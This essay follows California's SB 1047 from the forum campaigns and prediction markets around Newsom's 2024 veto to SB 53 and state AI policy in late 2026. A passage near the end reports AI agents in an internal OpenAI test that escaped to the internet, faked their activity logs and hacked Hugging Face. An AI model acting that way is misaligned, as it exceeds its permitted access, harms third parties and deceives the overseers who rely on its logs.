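After the legislature passed the bill, supporters had only Newsom left to persuade. In September, ThomasW, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, posted *How to help crucial AI safety legislation pass* (2024) on the EA Forum. The post called SB 1047 the most significant AI safety legislation in the country and perhaps the world. A milder version on LessWrong told readers how to help "if you want to". Both argued that Congress was unlikely to pass anything similar soon, so a veto might leave the public without comparable legal protection for a couple of years.

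ThomasW asked for individually written letters to Newsom, saved as PDF files and sent by email. The EA Forum version of the request recommended half a page to two pages, with no philosophy and nothing very technical. ThomasW then asked writers to think of five friends or relatives who might also write, ideally Californians, parents or people who did not usually get involved in technology policy. Writers could draft a letter for a friend, based on what the friend had told them, and send it to the friend for approval.

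Several readers said they had written letters, including one in New Zealand. A commenter who had worked for someone in government almost 20 years earlier advised them not to spend long on it, because that office had counted the letters for each side without reading them. ThomasW agreed that nobody was likely to read a letter closely but said it still mattered that each one was different. One reader spent about 30 minutes on the task, rather than the 10 advertised in the post. Others were confused by a warning on the governor's contact page that appeared to rule out attachments. ThomasW explained that it applied only to the web form.

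Another reader asked whether Newsom could still request amendments. He could not, since the session was over. The September letter writers could therefore only ask him to sign or veto the bill, while the August callers could have argued for particular clauses.

This kind of campaign needs simple messages, and one LessWrong commenter thought the forum's own discussion had suffered. Commenting on Mowshowitz's late-August roundup, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024), they wrote that political fights over poor arguments had taken up so much attention that people had written too little about how the bill would change the risk of catastrophe. The commenter started from published safety plans, as Mowshowitz's guide had, but warned that a company could describe dangerous capabilities too vaguely for anyone to understand. They also liked the bill's internal channels for whistleblowers, but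 worried that an official who received a warning might lack the time or knowledge to act on it. They thought the bill would help most if governments also hired people who could understand what companies told them.

After the veto, the sponsors said that over 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 had signed a petition organised by the campaign group Accountable Tech. These self-reported figures do not show how many callers came from the forums, how many opponents contacted Newsom, or whether any of it affected him. The veto does not prove that the calls had no effect, since he might have been close to signing.

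### What the markets were asking

Forum users also bet on the outcome. Zvi Mowshowitz announced a market on the bill in a post on LessWrong on 14 February. The market ran on Manifold, a site where people trade on future events, mostly with play money. A "yes" share pays out if the event happens, so a price of 26 percent means that traders collectively give it about a 26 percent chance. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by betting against it.

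Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* would resolve "yes" only if the bill became law in substantially similar form. Mowshowitz would tolerate smaller changes but would not count a bill so gutted that it did essentially nothing. Before the final votes, the price therefore depended on expectations about the legislature as well as Newsom. If traders had put a 60 percent chance on the bill passing intact and a 50 percent chance on Newsom then letting it become law, the right price would have been 30 percent. The price measured expectations about Newsom alone only after the legislature had finished.

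Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78* in August that the debate mattered only so far as it influenced Newsom, since California's legislature never overrides a veto. Newsom had revealed little about his position. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, he equivocated when asked about the bill in May, saying that lawmakers had to respond to calls for regulation without overdoing it.

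### Why traders expected a veto

After the bill passed, the LessWrong user Akash asked why people put the chance of a veto at about 50 percent when governors veto only about 15 percent of bills. Akash addressed the question to Greenblatt, Eric Neyman and Neel Nanda, who had the largest bets against the bill becoming law. Greenblatt bet against it even though he thought it was probably net positive, and so did Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, even though he had publicly praised it as narrowly tailored to the most pressing risks.

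Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought 50 percent was much too low and gave about 80 percent. Another trader agreed with his reasons but gave about 60. That trader had bet heavily on a veto, partly as an "emotional hedge", a bet that pays out when something disappointing happens. Such hedging would have made a veto look more likely than traders believed it was, yet both estimates were above the market price.

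They rejected the 15 percent figure because it covers every bill that reaches the governor, including many that nobody opposes. Bills that had split the governor's own party would be a better comparison. Akash had thought SB 1047 was not very controversial among California politicians, but the trader who said 60 percent pointed to seven Democratic votes against it and to some Democrats who had not voted, which the trader considered a polite way of voting no. The trader guessed that few bills reaching Newsom had met as much Democratic opposition, but had not checked.

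A 15 percent chance of a veto is odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.18 to 1, while an 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, this argument justifies moving from 15 to 80 percent only if the special features of SB 1047 are about 23 times as common among vetoed bills as among signed ones. For 60 percent, they would have to be about 8.5 times as common. Nobody in the discussion had data on this, so the forecasts depended on how well each person understood Newsom's incentives.

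Opposition from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, seemed the strongest evidence that Newsom would veto the bill. In August she called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited other California Democrats in Congress who opposed it. One commenter believed she had never before spoken out against a state bill by a California Democrat. Nanda thought Newsom would not want to anger Pelosi or the large technology companies and had little to gain by signing.

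Akash asked why the same pressure had not stopped the legislators. Nanda replied that few people pay attention to individual legislators, who were probably annoyed at Pelosi for interfering in state business. Newsom, Nanda argued, would bear the responsibility alone, and he cared more about national politics because he wanted to be president. Akash had already listed reasons Newsom might sign: polls favoured the bill, he might not want to look soft on big technology companies, and he might actually care about making AI developers more open. Another commenter noted that Pelosi would be 88 at the next presidential election, so her influence might not last.

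Mowshowitz had interpreted Pelosi's statement differently. He found no concrete criticism of the bill in it, only appeals to other people's authority, and suspected that she had issued it because it "seemed like the thing to do". He thought a serious effort to fight the bill would have been less clumsy. He also reported that she had bought 10,000 shares in the chipmaker Nvidia in July, but did not know whether this influenced her. When a LessWrong commenter hinted at the same conflict of interest, someone replied that there was no particular reason to think it explained her position. After the veto, a trader on Mowshowitz's market was struck that she had cared enough to have a tweet ready. This is weak evidence against Mowshowitz's view that she was not seriously involved, but it does not show that she changed Newsom's mind.

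Others besides Pelosi also took sides on the bill. Mowshowitz's late-August roundup listed the *Los Angeles Times* editorial board and Elon Musk as supporters, and *The Economist* and OpenAI as opponents. OpenAI's main objection was that the federal government should handle the matter. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the real reason, because the company was supporting another California bill, AB 3211, which would require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video.

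### September prices and how to score them

By about 20 September the odds had changed a lot. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put a veto at 77 percent, a signature at 17 percent, and no action by the 30 September deadline at 6 percent. Since the bill would also become law if Newsom did nothing, this implied a 23 percent chance of it becoming law. Mowshowitz's market put that chance at 26 percent, and a third Manifold market, which covered only a veto, implied 25 percent. A Manifold copy of *Will California Senate Bill 1047*, a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, put it at 23 percent.

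These four prices agree closely, but they are hardly independent, because the same people could trade in all four markets and profit by closing any large gap. Some of the movement since Akash's question probably reflects new information, such as Newsom's warning in the weeks before the veto that the bill might have a "chilling effect". Mowshowitz's market resolved to "no" on the day of the veto.

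A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Newsom's veto an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04.

| Chance of a veto | Origin | Score after the veto | Score if the bill had become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | The base rate Akash cited | 0.72 | 0.02 |
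| 50% | The approximate market view Akash questioned | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | The other trader's answer | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 77% | Manifold, about 20 September | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 80% | Nanda's answer | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Nanda's forecast of 80 percent has the best score in the table, but it may not have been the best forecast. Suppose the true chance of a veto, given what people knew when Akash asked, was 60 percent. Nanda would then have been overconfident. A forecast of 80 percent would score 0.04 if Newsom vetoed the bill and 0.64 if he signed it, for an average of 0.28. A forecast of 60 percent would average 0.24 and one of 50 percent would average 0.25, both better than 80 percent.

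Forecasters are *well calibrated* if events they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If someone gave 80 percent to 50 different events and 40 happened, the forecasts would look well calibrated, but if only 30 happened, 60 percent would have been more accurate. A single veto is consistent with every forecast in the table, even the lowest, because events with a 15 percent chance still happen about one time in seven. Manifold later ran markets on other state AI bills, such as *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, but a handful of related bills would still be far too few to check calibration.

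The different dates also make the comparison less fair. The market's score improved from 0.25 to 0.05 between Akash's question and 20 September, and a trader could have matched that improvement just by waiting for news. Nanda's forecast is more impressive than the later price because he made it when the market was near 50 percent. But Akash had sought out the people betting most heavily against the bill, who were always likely to give high probabilities of a veto. If Newsom had signed, the people with the largest bets on the other side would have looked just as perceptive.

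## Explanations of the veto and lessons for later state bills

### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom objected mainly to the basis on which SB 1047 regulated models. In his veto message of 29 September 2024, he wrote that the bill singled out models by their cost and the amount of computing behind them, and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model would therefore face strict rules even when doing something trivial, while a small specialised model that might be just as dangerous would face none. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security".

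Newsom also wanted AI rules to be based on evidence about how the systems and their abilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that companies must adopt safety protocols, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. On the same day, he named a group of expert advisers that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher who had opposed the bill.

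### Guesses about his motives

In an October LessWrong post, Mowshowitz did not believe the complaint about small models. Newsom had warned only weeks earlier of a "chilling effect", and now he seemed to be faulting the bill for sparing smaller developers. Mowshowitz thought a bill that covered them would have been even more likely to be vetoed. He left open whether Newsom sincerely thought the bill harmful, perhaps because opponents had misled him, or had given in to lobbying and done what suited his career.

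Newsom's two complaints do not strictly contradict each other, since a size threshold could both burden harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. But Newsom proposed no way of covering the small ones, so Mowshowitz had good grounds for doubting the stated reason for the veto, though he had much less evidence for the one he chose instead.

One commenter on an EA Forum link post noted that Newsom had given several reasons besides the bill's weakness, including a preference for dealing with known, demonstrable risks such as deepfakes. Someone asked whether Newsom was serious. A commenter who admitted to not being very well informed answered "95%+ lip service" and thought Newsom cared about little except power. This commenter was judging Newsom's character and offered no evidence about the veto itself.

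A blogger who had talked to people in the campaign for the bill suspected that the investor Ron Conway had influenced the veto. Conway had helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, had given $200,000 to oppose it, and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. If so, Conway had access to Newsom, and Newsom had reason to be grateful to him, but nobody produced evidence that this decided the veto.

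Newsom also announced the veto on a Sunday, and Dean Ball remarked that the timing would attract as little attention as possible. Mowshowitz inferred that Newsom knew the bill was popular. Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 percent in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a polling and advocacy group, which Ball had helped to word a neutral question. The institute's earlier poll, which critics had called biased, found 59 to 20 percent in favour.

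Mowshowitz used the market's reaction to the veto to test the claim that the bill would have crippled the industry. He saw no major movement in technology shares when markets opened on Monday, and concluded from Nvidia's price in particular that the bill could not have mattered much to AI as a whole. But traders on Manifold had already put the chance of the bill becoming law at only about 25 percent. If the law would have cut Nvidia's value by 4 percent, the veto should have raised the price by about 1 percent, which is hard to tell from an ordinary day's movement. The market reaction is therefore evidence against a disaster for the industry, but it does not rule out a moderate cost.

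A LessWrong reader asked why OpenAI and Meta had worked so hard against the bill if it was so mild. The reader suspected that they expected a lot of useless paperwork and safety testing designed to impress journalists. Another commenter thought companies feared the bill's legal definitions. A city can easily pass a new fire rule for restaurants, the commenter argued, because the law already defines restaurants, and legislators could build on definitions of AI models and computing thresholds in the same way. The commenter cited no statement or document from any company, so this account of the companies' motives is a guess, but California soon tested its prediction about later laws.

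### Ball's defence and Mowshowitz's warning

Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto the bill. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he argued that the bill tried to do too much at once. It dealt with liability, identity checks on data-centre customers, a new auditing industry with its own regulator, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and he thought only liability had received much public debate.

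Mowshowitz could find nobody except Ball who thought any of Newsom's words were sincere. Newsom's promises to regulate persuaded Ball. Newsom said he had signed 17 other AI bills that session, and he had written plainly that more rules would come.

That prospect worried Ball, because Newsom seemed to favour *use-based* regulation, which puts duties on the people who apply AI to particular tasks. Such rules usually start with "high-stakes" uses, a category that tends to grow. Ball pointed out that official definitions of critical infrastructure include casinos and ballparks. California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

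Mowshowitz agreed, and also expected a growing list of things that nobody may let an AI do, which would bind even the small companies and academics SB 1047 did not cover. He expected many of the duties to be absolute, whereas SB 1047 would have required only reasonable care. He discussed AB 2013, which Newsom had signed, as an early sign of this. It requires anyone who offers a new or substantially modified AI system to Californians to publish details of its training data, whatever the developer's size.

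He also thought use-based rules would do nothing about catastrophes. People can use a general model for almost any purpose, and a terrorist will not obey a rule about permitted uses, so only the developer can prevent the harm. This argument is strong when applied to the harms SB 1047 addressed, but weaker for something like automated hiring, where the employer decides how to use the system and the state can easily find the employer.

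Mowshowitz thought the only alternatives to regulating models and computing were a European-style regime or almost nothing. A commenter objected that the European Union's AI Act itself regulates models directly. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 1047's computing threshold, to evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and secure them.

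Some of the bill's supporters responded to the veto by looking for new allies. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should ally with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to support one very broad AI bill. Ball urged them not to, and suggested working on parts of SB 1047 separately, such as audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. Mowshowitz was willing to compromise with other groups, but not to support a destructive bill for the sake of the damage it would do.

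He also begged readers not to try a ballot proposition, in which Californians vote on a law directly, saying that nothing was bad enough to justify one. A LessWrong commenter found this inconsistent. People who normally distrust regulation had supported SB 1047 because they thought AI might be catastrophic, and the commenter asked why they shouldn't make the same exception for ballot propositions. The commenter wanted to try another bill first, in close coordination with Newsom, but expected a proposition to pass easily.

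The polls gave the commenter's view some support, though Mowshowitz conceded that most voters had hardly thought about the subject, and an expensive campaign might have changed their minds. Computing thresholds need regular revision, which would also be harder under a ballot proposition because California's legislature generally cannot amend a law passed by voters unless that law allows it.

### What Trazzi learned from the documentary

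Michaël Trazzi started work on a documentary about SB 1047 in September 2024 and released it in May 2025, with a summary of the findings on LessWrong. Trazzi compared letters opposing the bill and concluded that the same arguments passed from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress, and then to Nancy Pelosi.

The later steps are the best documented, because the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both cited Li. The evidence for the first step is weaker, since Andreessen Horowitz was a lead investor in Li's startup but Li could have reached the same view independently. Repeated wording can show where an argument came from, but not why each person adopted it.

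Trazzi described several other conflicts of interest. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill, had a daughter on Google's legal team. Pelosi held Nvidia shares, and Trazzi believed she was also motivated by the possibility that her daughter Christine would run against Wiener to succeed her. Trazzi reported that Anthropic faced conflicting pressure from employees who wanted to support the bill and from Amazon, a major investor, which disliked the identity checks on cloud customers. Anthropic's July letter had opposed those checks as a duplicate of federal rules, which is consistent with either Amazon's influence or the letter's stated reason.

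Trazzi rejected as false the popular criticism that developers would need a kill switch for open models that other people had downloaded. The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) supports Trazzi, because a full shutdown applies only to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Mowshowitz had complained about this limit in February.

Trazzi took some of the bill's critics seriously. Many startup founders at a party celebrating the veto were sincerely worried about open-source AI, and Trazzi agreed that the duty of reasonable care would have discouraged Meta from publishing its models' weights. Another of these critics, Gabriel Weil, thought the bill too weak and wanted punitive damages and strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm even if it was careful. The final text let the Attorney General seek punitive damages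 but kept the weaker standard of reasonable care.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

Newsom's advisers published their report in June 2025. In July, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt another bill, SB 53, around their recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states. The table compares SB 1047 as passed with SB 53 as enacted. The full text of SB 53 is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

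| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing, or of costly fine-tunes | Developers who use more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Required, along with reasonable care and a ban on release at unreasonable risk | Required, and the company must follow it; no minimum standard of safety |
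| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for incidents that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None; the plan must describe the company's use of outside assessors |
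| Liability | The Attorney General could seek damages and injunctions | No new claim for damages; other laws still apply |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, after harm or at imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |

SB 53 has a simple solution to the derivative-model problem that Mowshowitz and Greenblatt had discussed. It counts the computing a developer itself uses, including any it adds to an existing model. A company that used 10^27 FLOP to further train somebody else's model would be covered, while a startup that lightly fine-tuned the same model would not.

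The penalties under SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in size and timing. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered and $100 million for a billion-dollar training run, but only once there was harm or an imminent risk of it. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for failing to publish its plan or for breaking it, even if nothing has gone wrong. The maximum fine per violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company it can apply to. SB 53's approach is close to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, but without the shared liability after a catastrophe.

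Late amendments had weakened SB 53 further. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that these changes had weakened safeguards critics wanted. The narrow definition matters most when no law has been broken. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer outside the risk team who reports a violation, but SB 53 gives that engineer no special protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

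### How the warning turned out

Newsom had objected to regulating models by size, but he then signed a law that covers only models above the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as SB 1047 and places most of its duties on rich companies. The California Legislature acknowledged the gap in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which note that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. Newsom's signature is the best evidence that Mowshowitz was right to distrust his complaint about small models, though it does not show whether lobbying, ambition or honest worry about SB 1047's costs mattered most in the veto. Ball was right to take Newsom's promises seriously, because Newsom consulted experts and then regulated, as he had said he would.

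Mowshowitz's forecast was less accurate. He had acknowledged that Newsom might change his mind, but he expected use-based rules to replace rules on frontier developers. California adopted frontier rules, in SB 53, within a year of the veto. SB 53 places almost no requirements on small companies and academics.

Rules on particular uses of AI did spread after the veto. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, and the law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes bills in other states on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. But Newsom had been signing narrower AI bills before he vetoed SB 1047, and public worry about chatbots and deepfakes would have produced more such bills anyway. This doesn't show that the veto caused these laws and bills, or that they have been worse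 for everyone.

Ball's advice to split up the bill is closer to what happened next. Transparency and whistleblower protection came first, in SB 53, and California took up auditing separately in 2026. SB 53 also fits the LessWrong comment about vocabulary, because it put "frontier model" and "frontier developer" into state law, where later bills can use them. This doesn't show whether companies had opposed SB 1047 for that reason, and at least one, Anthropic, supported SB 53.

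### New York, Illinois and the campaigners' account

New York was still considering its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) said California had traded away safety and liability provisions to pass its law first. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

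Sneha Revanur, who founded SB 1047 co-sponsor Encode (formerly Encode Justice), argued in a May 2026 interview posted on the EA Forum that the failed bill had made SB 53 possible. Revanur said it had accustomed legislators to the idea of regulating frontier AI, built a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and got Newsom's attention. Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system", and he then convened the experts whose recommendations went into SB 53.

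The last step is well supported, since Newsom himself wrote in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that SB 53 built on the group's report. But Revanur had helped lead the campaign, and so had an obvious reason to see value in its defeat. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law sooner, and legislators could have learned from that too.

Revanur claimed only a modest immediate effect for the California and New York laws, since many companies already published safety plans voluntarily. Revanur saw a larger benefit in capable states building the means to act quickly if Congress did not. Each law also makes the next one easier. Illinois, for example, required outside audits, which California had not. Revanur was also proud that negotiators had got SB 53 to cover models that companies use only internally. SB 1047 would have applied to most internal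 use as well, so this partly restored what the veto had blocked, though SB 53's requirement for regular summaries of internal risks is new.

### California in late 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, despite an executive order from President Trump discouraging state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The law's first serious test came that summer, when AI agents in an internal test at OpenAI exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, faked parts of their activity logs and hacked another company, Hugging Face. State officials found that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

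Wiener told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text mostly supports him. It counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, as a safety incident if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that the incident raised that risk, but the definition did not require anyone to have been hurt.

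The closest category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Faked logs look like an example, but the deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since asked for SB 53 to be strengthened.

Newsom responded in September by signing two laws on auditing and then, on the 18th, issuing the executive order. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order asks experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but does not yet require a shutoff.

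*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), posted on LessWrong, reviewed California's existing AI safety measures. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited. Moses gave high priority to outside evaluation and to safety standards that models must meet before release, and wanted a new shutdown law when the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Moses thought SB 53's whistleblower protection was good enough for now, a more favorable view than Winshell's.

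The only early comment came from LessWrong user Raemon, who understood SB 53 to be the same as the watered-down SB 1047 and asked why Newsom had signed one and not the other. Raemon wondered whether Newsom had already shown that he stood up for innovation and could now present the law as his own idea, or whether the politics had changed. A simpler possible explanation, based on the two texts, is that SB 53 required much less. It did not require audits or a shutdown capability, imposed no duty of reasonable care and set far smaller penalties.

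Raemon was not very interested in safety requirements, expecting them to be little more than a speed bump, and wanted to slow training itself. By early December, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator were introducing a bill with that aim, which would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.
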